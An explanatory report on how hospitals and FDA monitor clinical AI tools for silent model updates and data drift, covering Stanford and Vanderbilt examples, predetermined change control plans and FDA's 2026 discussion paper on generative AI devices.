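Stanford's data illustrate two of these problems. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users rate its answers, and two-thirds of the ratings are positive. Users approved of 67.3% of summaries of a patient's history when they requested one directly and 77.3% when they phrased the request as a question. If direct requests rose from half to 80% of the rated summaries, approval would fall by three percentage points with no change in the model.

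Total response time is also a weak indicator of a model change, because ChatEHR spends much of that time assembling the record. Assembly takes about two-thirds of the time for large records and over 95% for the most complex ones. If the host switched to a model that took twice as long, the total for one of the most complex records would rise by less than 5%. Engineers would have to time the model separately to detect the slowdown reliably.

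A tool's override rate needs to be compared with its own baseline. *AI Monitoring*, a post by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model for predicting heart failure readmissions that had an acceptable AUROC but was wrong about most of the patients it flagged. If a care team gets ten alerts a week and only one or two are right, it soon learns to ignore them all. The override rate would then be high from the start, and a further decline in the model's performance would barely raise it.

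A fall in edits is especially hard to interpret. Drafts may have improved, but Shah and colleagues warn that clinicians may check less as they get used to the software. They suggest tracking how often users open the source documents. If edits and source checks fell together, a hospital would have reason to review a sample of notes before concluding that the tool had improved.

### Why a useful alert spoils its own accuracy figures

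Outcomes can also be misleading when clinicians act on the predictions. The earlier hypothetical product flags 80 of the 100 patients who would develop sepsis without early treatment, and 90 of the 900 who wouldn't. If early treatment prevents sepsis in half of the 80, those 40 patients will look like false alarms in the hospital's records.

| | If treatment prevents no cases | If treatment prevents half of the flagged cases |
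|---|---|---|
| Flagged, recorded as ill | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, recorded as well | 90 | 130 |
| Not flagged, recorded as ill | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 47% | 24% |

The model gives the same scores in both columns, but the hospital with the worse figures has 40 fewer cases of sepsis. If the vendor then changed the screen so that clinicians overlooked the alerts, those 40 patients would develop sepsis and the figures would return to 80% and 47%, so a harmful update would look like an improvement.

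The bias can also go in the opposite direction, for example when an alert prompts the tests and antibiotics that count towards a sepsis diagnosis. Because the direction varies, a hospital can't apply a standard correction.

One solution is to estimate accuracy from flagged patients whom clinicians didn't treat. This works only if some patients of every kind go untreated, and clinicians rarely leave the sickest untreated. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) compares such choices and concludes that average performance isn't always the best measure to monitor. Measures that condition on patients' characteristics can require weaker assumptions, but they may be harder to interpret.

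A shadow run avoids the bias from the new version's own alerts. *DEPLOYR*, an earlier Stanford system for running custom models inside Epic's record software, supports shadow runs. But if the old version stays live, clinicians will still treat the patients it flags, and those treatments will affect both versions' figures. A hospital could also withhold a small random share of alerts, but that would be hard to justify for a condition as dangerous as sepsis.

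### Two models in live use at Vanderbilt

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) examined the stored scores of two models running at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, whereas most studies of declining performance use research data. It describes two changes, either of which could easily be mistaken for the effect of an update.

Vanderbilt developed VSAIL, which estimates a patient's risk of having suicidal thoughts or attempting suicide within 30 days. The team tracked the number needed to screen, which is how many flagged patients staff must assess to find one true case, so a lower number is better.

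| VSAIL | Median number needed to screen | Equivalent positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 19 | 5.3% |
| From February 2021, all patients | 136 | 0.7% |
| From February 2021, original group only | 22 | 4.5% |

The abrupt sevenfold rise was data drift, which Vanderbilt caused by starting to use VSAIL on a much broader group of patients. Such a rise can look like a broken model or a bad update, but the model did about as well as before in the original group. The team could establish this because it had stored the scores and knew which patients belonged to that group.

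The other model, LACE+, predicts readmission within 30 days of discharge. Researchers in Ontario developed it, and Vanderbilt calibrated it to its own patients. The team calculated the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions for each month from January 2018 to March 2022. The ratio varied without a clear trend for two and a half years, then may have begun to fall in the last year. Fewer readmissions than predicted could mean that care had improved or that the model had begun to overestimate risk. Some patients may also have been readmitted to other hospitals, which Vanderbilt's records would not show.

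Vanderbilt could check its own model's code and retrain it. Licenses for proprietary models may forbid hospitals from recalibrating or retraining them, so a hospital that finds a decline may have to switch the model off or wait for the vendor to fix it. Some model owners give clear notice of updates. The American College of Surgeons updates its surgical risk models about twice a year, posts a banner about recent changes on its online calculator, and asks users to report concerns.

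The team also noted that clinicians may spot a failing tool before the monitoring detects it. *Human centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes a system that Vanderbilt University has since designed, with dashboards and a page for each model.

### Monitoring shared capabilities instead of single tasks

VSAIL and LACE+ are each used for one task, so a hospital can give each its own measure, but a general language model may be used for hundreds. Shah and colleagues sorted requests to ChatEHR into 849 groups of medical tasks, and only 10 of the 20 most common groups matched a task in the set of medical benchmarks Stanford uses.

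Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose monitoring the abilities that many tasks share, such as summarizing, extracting facts or translating. They argue that traditional monitoring assumes a model's performance will decline as patients become less like those in its training data. That assumption doesn't straightforwardly apply to a general model, which was never trained for one task in one population. Its performance depends more on prompts, how up to date its knowledge is and how people use it.

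Kellogg and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital with three tools that summarize hospital stays, visit notes and patients' discharge instructions, respectively. Each tool occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When staff pool the reports, they find that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. They shorten the inputs to all three tools, which fixes the problem. Kellogg and colleagues do not report a trial of this approach.

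The CUSUM arithmetic supports part of the argument. If clinicians review 50 notes a week from each of three tools, and an update to a shared model doubles errors in all three, a pooled chart collects 150 notes a week. It reaches a limit of 4 in three to four weeks, compared with ten weeks for a chart of one tool.

But pooling can hide a change that affects only one tool. Suppose a vendor edits the prompt of the visit-note tool and its error rate rises from 2% to 4%, while the others stay at 2%. The pooled rate is then 2.7%, below the 2.9% at which the total starts to climb, so the pooled chart would probably not signal for a long time. A separate chart for that tool would detect the change, though it would still take ten weeks. A hospital that has the resources should keep both kinds of chart.

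Pooling by model also requires the hospital to know which products use the same model, and vendors don't always say. Kellogg and colleagues concede that nobody has a complete list of capabilities, that staff can't check every measure for every model, and that the language models that would do much of the grading need checking themselves. They also acknowledge that some employees use their own prompts without the hospital's knowledge. High-risk tasks will probably still need separate monitoring.

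### How many hospitals monitor, and who should pay

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 82% of those hospitals had evaluated models for accuracy, 74% had evaluated them for bias and 79% monitored them after launch.

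*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* gives a lower figure for monitoring in 2024, 58.1%. It may be lower than the 79% mainly because it counts all hospitals, not only the 71% that used predictive AI, and 79% of that 71% is 56% of all hospitals. For 2023, MedTech Dive reports that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data. The 2023 question may have been stricter than the one that produced the 82%, so the two figures don't establish a rise in evaluation.

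All of these figures probably overstate how closely hospitals monitor their models. ASTP found that fewer hospitals monitored all or most of them, and a hospital can answer yes in a survey while monitoring very little. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, an official at a major academic center recalled that about five years earlier the center had monitored nothing. It then settled on checking each model once a year, which could leave a harmful update in place for months.

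The surveys of monitoring are also about predictive models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 69% used predictive AI, largely because note-writing tools had spread quickly. Monitoring methods are least mature for generative tools. IHI says that best practices for monitoring them are still developing, and that most organizations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews even for older models.

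Cost is the main objection to monitoring. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge the burden on health systems with limited resources, and IHI says most systems lack the staff and money to monitor comprehensively. Running the models is a small part of the expense. ChatEHR's chat window costs Stanford about $1,500 a month in model fees, but Stanford also employs data scientists and engineers who can build the checks and interpret the results.

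A small hospital also has a statistical problem, because it has fewer notes to check and buying better software won't increase that number. If its tool writes only 50 notes a week, the hospital will wait ten weeks for the alarm in the earlier example, even if clinicians review every note.

Healthcare Dive reports that when FDA asked for comments on measuring how AI devices perform in use, hospitals and medical groups supported monitoring but said manufacturers should do it. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) was written on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations. Vendors have advantages, since they know when they have updated a product and can pool results from many customers. But Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found post-release monitoring plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with FDA.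 Vendors also can't see most of what happens to a patient after an alert unless the hospital shares its records.

Small hospitals could instead pool their results. The Vanderbilt team suggests using health information exchanges, the networks that hospitals already use to share records, and Kellogg and colleagues propose a shared monitoring service for institutions that use the same language models. Ten hospitals that each reviewed 50 notes a week from the same version of a tool would together reach the 500-note alarm in one week. They would need to agree on what counts as an error, and the pooled average could still hide the effect of an update that reached only one hospital.

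## FDA's predetermined change control plans

Hospitals could interpret their monitoring results more easily if they knew when a vendor had changed a product and how it had tested the change. For AI products that are medical devices, FDA can authorize a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the manufacturer, usually the vendor, lists in advance the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without seeking authorization again. A PCCP covers updates, and it addresses data drift only if the manufacturer names drift as a reason to retrain the model.

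### When a change needs a new submission

Most AI devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The regulation quoted in FDA's guidance on device changes requires the manufacturer to submit a new 510(k) before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The rule is stricter for the highest-risk devices, which need premarket approval. Their manufacturers generally need FDA's agreement to any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

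The manufacturer first judges whether a change is significant. If it decides that a change to a 510(k) device is not significant, it records the change in its own files, and hospitals may not be told. PCCPs don't cover these changes, because FDA limits the plans to changes that would otherwise need a submission. A vendor might consider new serving software too minor for a submission, but such software degraded Claude's answers in August 2025.

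FDA proposed PCCPs in 2019, and Congress authorized them in December 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. It differs little from the December 2024 version. The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025) reports that FDA removed references to Biden-era AI policy, and Brown and Szewczyk's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), lists the same three parts and examples as the earlier version.

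The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer must follow a plan once FDA has authorized it. Deviating from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA could seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

### One planned change from start to finish

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is an AI product for intensive care. It reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure from a patient monitor and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms without missing many more unstable patients.

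In the description of modifications, the manufacturer would name this change and its performance goals. FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original version detects 90% of episodes and the plan allows a loss of at most three percentage points. The manufacturer should also state there whether updates are automatic, whether every hospital gets the same update, and how often to expect them.

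The modification protocol covers data, retraining, testing and release. In it, the manufacturer would explain which patients' data it will collect, how it will decide whether a patient was truly unstable, and how it will keep the test cases away from its developers. It would also set the pass marks. For example, the manufacturer might test both versions on 500 episodes. The old version detects 450 and the new one 445, missing 15 that the old version detected and detecting 10 that it missed. Sensitivity has dropped by one percentage point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.96 points to a gain of 0.96, so the update just passes. With 200 episodes and the same proportions, the interval would extend to a loss of 4.1 points, and the update would fail. To be released, the new version must also show a statistically significant drop in false alarms.

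FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version. Otherwise, five updates could each pass while lowering sensitivity by one percentage point, reducing it from 90% to 85% overall.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. For example, retraining a model to give fewer false alarms might stop nurses from ignoring real ones, but it could also make the model worse for patients who are rare in the new data. The manufacturer has to explain how its tests would reveal such a decline. If the plan lists several changes, the assessment should also cover their combined effect.

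If the update passes, the manufacturer revises the labeling, tells users and releases the new version without another submission. If it fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer records the result and does not release the update.

FDA also describes a change that falls outside this plan. The retrained model is no better at detecting instability, but the manufacturer notices that it can now predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise the feature. A listed change can also fall outside its plan. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but needs a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard in its tests.

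A plan can also extend a product to new scanners or new versions of a scanner's software. Such a plan for the mammography AI in Grampian could have specified how to test it with version 1.8 of the mammography machines' software, but someone would still have had to notice the upgrade.

### What a hospital learns about an update

Federal law lets FDA require labeling, including instructions for use, that keeps a device safe to use as it changes. But most details about predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are recommendations, and FDA raises some important points only as questions for the manufacturer to consider.

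| Information or option | Status |
|---|---|
| Adequate directions for use | Required |
| New device identifier for a new version | Required for devices that must carry one |
| Statement that the product uses machine learning and has a PCCP | Recommended; FDA may require it |
| Description of each change, the supporting data and current performance | Recommended; FDA may require it |
| Explanation of how users will hear about changes, such as a version history | Recommended; FDA may require it |
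| Minimum notice before an update | None set |
| Chance to read the new labeling first, or to opt out | A question for the manufacturer |
| Return to an earlier version | A question for the manufacturer |

The statement about the PCCP should make users aware that updates may change the product's performance, its inputs or how they use it. After an update, the labeling should describe what the manufacturer changed and how well the product now performs. The labeling should match the version in use, including any changes made only for that site.

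FDA asks manufacturers whether users will be able to opt out of an update, but a manufacturer could answer no. The guidance therefore gives a hospital no right to decline or delay one. To run its saved cases on a new version before switching, a hospital needs advance notice, access to that version and permission to wait, so it should negotiate all three in its contract. It should also ask for the version number to appear with each result, which FDA likewise raises as a question.

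A dated version history would keep a PCCP update from being silent, but revised instructions that omit the date of the change might not.

### How many devices have plans

One of the first PCCPs was for Caption Guidance, software that coaches users as they take ultrasound images of the heart. FDA authorized the software in February 2020, nearly three years before Congress wrote PCCPs into law, and mentioned its PCCP in the agency's 2021 action plan for AI software. GE HealthCare's software for planning cancer treatment appears to be a recent case, since Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reports that it can evolve without restarting the regulatory process. PCCPs can also cover manual changes, so having one doesn't mean a product updates itself.

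Few manufacturers have adopted predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a PCCP. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) gives the share of plans for which the researchers found each element.

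| Element | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of changes | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Among the plans that specified how the manufacturer would notify users, 70% included changes to the labeling or instructions, 33% a message in the software itself, 30% written messages sent directly to users, and 18% release notes. More than half (55%) included at least two methods. Busy clinicians are unlikely to reread the instructions, so a hospital should make someone responsible for checking them.

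*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found similar gaps. It identified 34 radiology AI devices with PCCPs in FDA's records up to April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The review scored their public documents on an eight-point scale based on FDA's guidance, and the scores ranged from 0 to 8, with a mean of 5. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or specified how much drift would lead the manufacturer to retrain the model. The review also counted 170 devices with PCCPs across all specialties, but this figure seems to include devices without AI, so it doesn't contradict the count of 43.

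A hospital can look up a product in FDA's public 510(k) database, which shows whether it has an authorized PCCP. However, the database and the device's summary disagreed for nine of the 34 radiology devices, so the hospital should check both. Some manufacturers file a statement instead of a public summary, and FDA expects them to give information about the plan to anyone who asks.

### The case for and against

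Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that PCCPs may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve. For example, if a manufacturer discovers that its software misses bleeding on images from a new scanner, a suitable PCCP lets it release a fix as soon as the fix passes the agreed tests. Otherwise, hospitals might have to keep using the faulty version while FDA reviews the fix.

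Setting the tests in advance also makes it harder to excuse a bad result. A manufacturer that has already paid to retrain a model has a strong reason to decide afterwards that a small loss of sensitivity is acceptable. An authorized plan prevents this unless FDA agrees to change the acceptance criteria.

It is less certain whether PCCPs speed up improvements. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that outsiders can see little evidence of whether the program delivers the efficiencies manufacturers want. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and conclude that unidentified barriers remain.

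The main objection is that the manufacturer tests its own update and FDA doesn't see the results before release. Manufacturers also supply the test data in an ordinary 510(k), but an FDA reviewer can question those results before the change reaches patients. With a PCCP, the reviewer can question only the method. The manufacturer must keep records that FDA can inspect, and it should summarize past changes if it later files a new submission. But that submission may come years later or never, and inspections need staff. The FDA Group cites an August 2025 ProPublica analysis that found FDA had lost more than 400 workers who support inspections and over 20% of the staff at its device center.

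Repeated testing is another weakness. Suppose an unacceptable update has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer retrains the model ten times without improving it and tests each version on new cases, the chance that at least one version passes is 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰). If the manufacturer reuses the same test cases instead, developers can gradually learn which changes raise the score on those cases. FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. A plan could also limit the number of attempts or require a second test on new cases before release.

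A PCCP can also rely on the wrong performance measure for a particular hospital. A plan that set a pass mark only for AUROC would have allowed the CAD4TB update that tripled missed tuberculosis cases at an unchanged threshold in KwaZulu-Natal. FDA asks manufacturers to check that a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, doesn't cause an unacceptable loss in another, such as specificity. This check protects a hospital only if the manufacturer tests the threshold the hospital uses.

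Hospitals arguably see too little of these plans, but they usually know even less about upcoming changes when there is no plan. A public list of planned changes helps a hospital choose its test cases. For example, if the manufacturer of the intensive care product plans to reduce false alarms, the hospital should save plenty of episodes in which the alarm was right, because a less sensitive version might miss them.

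### Planned changes in the EU and UK

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. If the manufacturer specified a change at the first assessment, it doesn't count as a substantial modification and so doesn't require a new assessment. That provision doesn't yet apply to medical devices, and the organizations that certify devices under EU law generally still have to assess significant changes. In 2023 the UK's regulator joined FDA and Health Canada in publishing five guiding principles for PCCPs, but these don't exempt changes from review. In October 2026 US and UK officials were still working on rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

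### Models and software outside the plans

A PCCP binds the device manufacturer but not the company that supplies its foundation model. If the supplier replaces a hosted model before the manufacturer has tested the new one, the device will use an untested model on patients, and the change won't have followed the plan. The manufacturer remains responsible for the device and must determine afterwards whether the change needed a new submission. It can reduce this risk through its contract with the supplier. FDA (2026) has asked for comments on generative AI devices, including those built on another company's model.

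Much clinical software never goes through FDA review. Federal law excludes some software from the definition of a medical device, including certain tools that support clinicians' decisions and let them check the reasoning. Microsoft states that Dragon Copilot isn't a medical device. Products with similar functions can also fall under different rules. FDA (2026) cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis software in April 2026, while Epic's first sepsis model had spread to hundreds of hospitals without clearance. Bayesian Health must therefore consider whether each change needs a new 510(k), an obligation Epic didn't have when it replaced version 1.

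AI that hospitals build themselves, such as Stanford's ChatEHR, is also hard to classify. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has argued that Congress should write separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he doesn't want these models regulated as commercial devices or left unregulated, and that three other experts support his plan.

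Hospitals can get information about some of the software FDA doesn't review through HTI-1, a federal health IT rule that the office now called ASTP finalized in December 2023. Since January 2025, the rule has required developers of certified health record software to give users 31 kinds of information about a predictive tool they supply as part of that software. These include the tool's purpose, its training data, how the developer tested it, and how often the developer checks and updates it. HTI-1 doesn't set a minimum accuracy, require FDA-style review of changes, or give hospitals a right to refuse an update. It also doesn't require the record vendor to provide this information for a tool that the hospital buys separately from another company.

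In December 2025 ASTP proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would remove these disclosure requirements, often called "model cards", as part of a wider cut in certification rules that ASTP said would reduce the burden on developers. HTI-1's requirements stand until a final rule removes them. Vendors could still share the information after that, but a hospital would have to secure it by contract, and a small hospital may have little power to insist. Hospitals that rely on model cards should save copies now, because an old description can help staff work out later what an update has changed.

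## FDA's 2026 discussion paper on devices built on another company's model

On August 18, 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper in which it asks, among other things, how device manufacturers should detect and handle changes made by the company that supplies their foundation model. The paper is not guidance or policy and proposes no rules. FDA left open whether it already has the legal authority for the approaches it describes.

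Any rules may be years away. The law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), points out that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance only years later. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks FDA could fit the proposed premarket tests into its existing processes but may need new powers for some of the postmarket monitoring.

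FDA's question about suppliers concerns updates, while its monitoring proposals also cover data drift. The paper is a request for advice, not a study of how often either harms patients.

### Which devices this concerns

The paper applies only to software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. FDA notes that documentation and patient outreach tools may not meet it, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions. An update to a hosted model could reach both a note-writing tool and a regulated device built on it, but FDA's proposals would cover only the device.

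Most of the more than 1,000 AI devices FDA has authorized do not use generative AI, MedTech Dive reported in August. But FDA has cleared at least one device that uses a language model. Innolitics identifies it as UpDoc's device, cleared on December 23, 2025, under 510(k) number K253281.

According to Innolitics, UpDoc's device uses a language model to converse with patients and a deterministic protocol to apply the treatment rules, with a clinician supervising. The protocol always gives the same result for the same inputs, so an update to the language model could not change the treatment rules. The update could still cause harm if the model began to misread patients' answers, because the protocol would then apply its rules to incorrect information.

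Public records don't always show whether a device depends on a foundation model. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* lists several devices whose FDA summaries use only general terms such as "machine learning", although other evidence links their makers to foundation models. For example, DeepHealth announced a partnership to build on a foundation model from the company HOPPR, but the summary for its Saige-Dx software doesn't mention a foundation model. The announcement doesn't prove that the cleared version uses HOPPR's model. To find out which supplier's updates could affect a device, a hospital will have to ask the vendor.

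### Testing the finished device

RAPS reports that, under the approach FDA describes, the manufacturer would test "the final user-facing device" rather than the foundation model alone. A model that does well on medical exam questions can still fail inside a product whose prompt cuts off half the patient's record.

Testing would begin with benchmarking, which means running the device on a large set of prepared cases. FDA lists ten areas these cases could cover, including recognizing emergencies, staying within the device's intended purpose, calculating doses by weight and kidney function, and giving consistent answers when a question is reworded. The manufacturer would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance. The graders, including any language model used as a grader, would be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the device's model.

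The manufacturer would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, it might use past patients' records, a shadow run, actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases or a prospective clinical study.

The benchmark results would also serve as a baseline for updates. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the manufacturer could test the same capabilities again after a change to the model, prompts, retrieval or guardrails. FDA calls this re-benchmarking.

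Re-benchmarking could miss a decline if the manufacturer checks only whether the device still passes. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes FDA's suggestion that a device might have to match a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". Suppose the median clinician gets 85% of the cases right and the device gets 93%. An update could lower the device's score to 86%, doubling its error rate from 7% to 14%, and the device would still pass. To catch the decline, the manufacturer would also need to compare the new results with the old ones case by case.

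Lenz points out that a manufacturer is supposed to derive its pass marks from the device's design requirements, but FDA doesn't discuss how to write such requirements for a product whose answers vary.

FDA is considering whether independent organizations could maintain test sets. Innolitics welcomes the idea of a shared test because reviewers could compare scores across devices. The test cases would have to stay private, like a hospital's own, because public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data, as FDA acknowledges.

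### Checks that don't depend on knowing about a change

Lenz explains that under FDA's quality rules, a design change triggers a manufacturer's duty to verify a device again after release. When a model provider makes a silent update, the manufacturer has changed nothing and may not know about the update, so nothing prompts a new test.

FDA therefore describes three kinds of monitoring that could run without a known change. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmark on a schedule, have independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, or watch for drift. Drift, as FDA uses the term, can come from changes in patients, in the data or in parts of the underlying model, according to Digital Health Insights. A drift alarm would thus give the manufacturer a reason to investigate but would not show whether the cause was an update or data drift. Rerunning saved cases would help distinguish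 the two.

FDA also asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and recognizes that someone would have to evaluate them too. If the supervisor and the device used the same foundation model, one update could make the device omit allergies and the supervisor stop detecting the omissions. A supervisor built on another company's model would be less exposed to this risk, though that company could also update its model at any time.

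### The voluntary master file

A manufacturer may know little about the model inside its device because the provider treats the details as trade secrets. FDA asks whether providers could give those details to the agency in a Foundation Model Device Master File. Submitting a file would be voluntary, and FDA would keep the contents confidential. With the provider's permission, a manufacturer could refer to the file in its own submission without seeing what it contains.

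Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), compares this to how FDA handles gel capsules for drugs. The capsule maker may not want to reveal its ingredients to the drug company, but FDA needs to know them to assess the drug. The comparison is less helpful for updates, because a drug company can test newly delivered capsules before using them, while a provider can replace a hosted model without delivering anything.

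The file could describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results on health care tests and in different groups of patients, and its safety guardrails. For updates, the most useful items are the availability of audit logs and what FDA calls "update notification commitments". A provider could leave out these commitments or submit no file at all. A hospital would have no right to read the file, so it might not know what the provider had promised. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its device was safe and effective.

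FDA recognizes that providers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Innolitics suggests that openness could help a provider attract device makers as customers. That seems plausible for a provider that specializes in medicine, but a general provider may earn too little from medical devices to accept limits on how it updates its models.

### One provider update, from release to discovery

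Suppose a manufacturer sells a device that exchanges messages with patients after they leave hospital and tells them when to seek emergency care. It handles 2,000 conversations a week, of which 20 involve a real emergency. The device detects 95% of these emergencies and misses about one a week. It also refers about 81 people a week to emergency care unnecessarily, for a total of about 100 referrals.

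One Monday, the model provider replaces the model but keeps its name. The new model gives more reassuring answers, and the device now recognizes only 85% of emergencies. It misses three a week instead of one, while the number of unnecessary referrals stays the same.

The manufacturer might not be told about a change, because the provider may not have committed to give notice, or may have promised it only for new model versions and not for changes to filters or serving software. The manufacturer would then have to rely on monitoring to discover the change.

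| Check | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Benchmark of 400 emergencies, repeated every 13 weeks | Recognized cases fall from 380 to 340, but up to 13 weeks late |
| Clinicians review 50 random conversations a week | They see a missed emergency about every 13 weeks, instead of every 40 |
| Count of emergency referrals | Falls from 100 to 98 a week, well within the usual range of about 81 to 119 |
| The same benchmark, repeated every night | Shows the fall by the next morning |

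In 13 weeks, the device would miss about 26 more emergencies than before. Reviewing random conversations would add little protection, because 99% of them involve no emergency. If every emergency occurred among the 200 conversations a week that mentioned chest pain or another worrying symptom, clinicians who chose their 50 from that group would see about three missed emergencies every four weeks instead of one. That signal would be much stronger, but it would still take several weeks to distinguish from bad luck.

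The nightly test resembles one that Innolitics raised with FDA in October 2024, when it asked whether nightly reruns would be enough to detect an unexpected model change by a cloud provider. A manufacturer could cut the cost by running a change detection test every hour and repeating the full benchmark only after an alarm. Both tests would have to use the same service and settings as patients' messages.

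The manufacturer could also find the change and decide that it didn't matter. If the update had lowered recognition only to 92%, the device would get 368 of the 400 benchmark cases right and meet a 90% threshold. It would still miss about 30 more emergencies a year than the old version.

FDA also hasn't settled what a manufacturer must do when the underlying model changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering requirements ranging from a note in the manufacturer's own records to authorization before the change goes live. Advance authorization can't work for a silent update, because the update is already reaching patients when the manufacturer finds it. A predetermined change control plan could cover some updates, but Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI may be hard to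 specify in advance. If the manufacturer only noted the change in its records, the hospital might never learn why the device had stopped giving the right advice.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it closely after release. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a premarket study covers a single model version and test population, frozen months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody could have predicted. It also says the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics sells help with both kinds of testing, but its argument about frozen versions is good, because in the emergency example even a perfect study of the old model would not show how the new one performs.

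The same example shows why the trade could be dangerous. A manufacturer could describe its monitoring as regular benchmarking, independent clinical review and drift detection, and all three could still miss a harmful update for three months. Before accepting weaker evidence at the start, FDA would need to know what size of decline the monitoring could detect and how soon. It would also need a way to make sure the company kept paying for monitoring once the device was on sale.

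Lenz doubts that FDA will go far in this direction. Existing guidance allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence for certain devices, but in her firm's experience the device center has been reluctant to allow this.

### What commenters asked for

FDA took comments until October 19, 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 came in, with widely differing advice.

Groups representing hospitals and doctors want FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, which represents telehealth organizations, also called for manufacturers to be accountable. It supports predetermined change control plans and federal-state "sandboxes", supervised settings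 for trying out new products (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that would protect patients while supporting "responsible medical device innovation".

Business groups put more weight on flexibility. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports matching requirements to risk, including those for monitoring after sale, but warns that sharp lines between risk categories could lead manufacturers to design products around the lines instead of the actual risks. The Chamber asks FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry, to test specific tasks instead of general "competency", and to give examples of when a shadow run would provide enough evidence. It also objects to treating a device as riskier simply because patients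 use it, and would instead consider whether anyone checks the output before it affects care.

The Chamber drew on feedback from device manufacturers, health systems and foundation model providers. These members may well want different things from an update policy. A manufacturer benefits from early notice of every change that could affect its device, but a provider with many kinds of customers benefits from being able to change its model quickly.

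AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, said after FDA's November 2024 advisory meeting that the agency already had enough authority over generative AI. The American College of Radiology disagreed and wanted FDA to update its review pathways, according to RAPS.

### Who should monitor, and who should give notice

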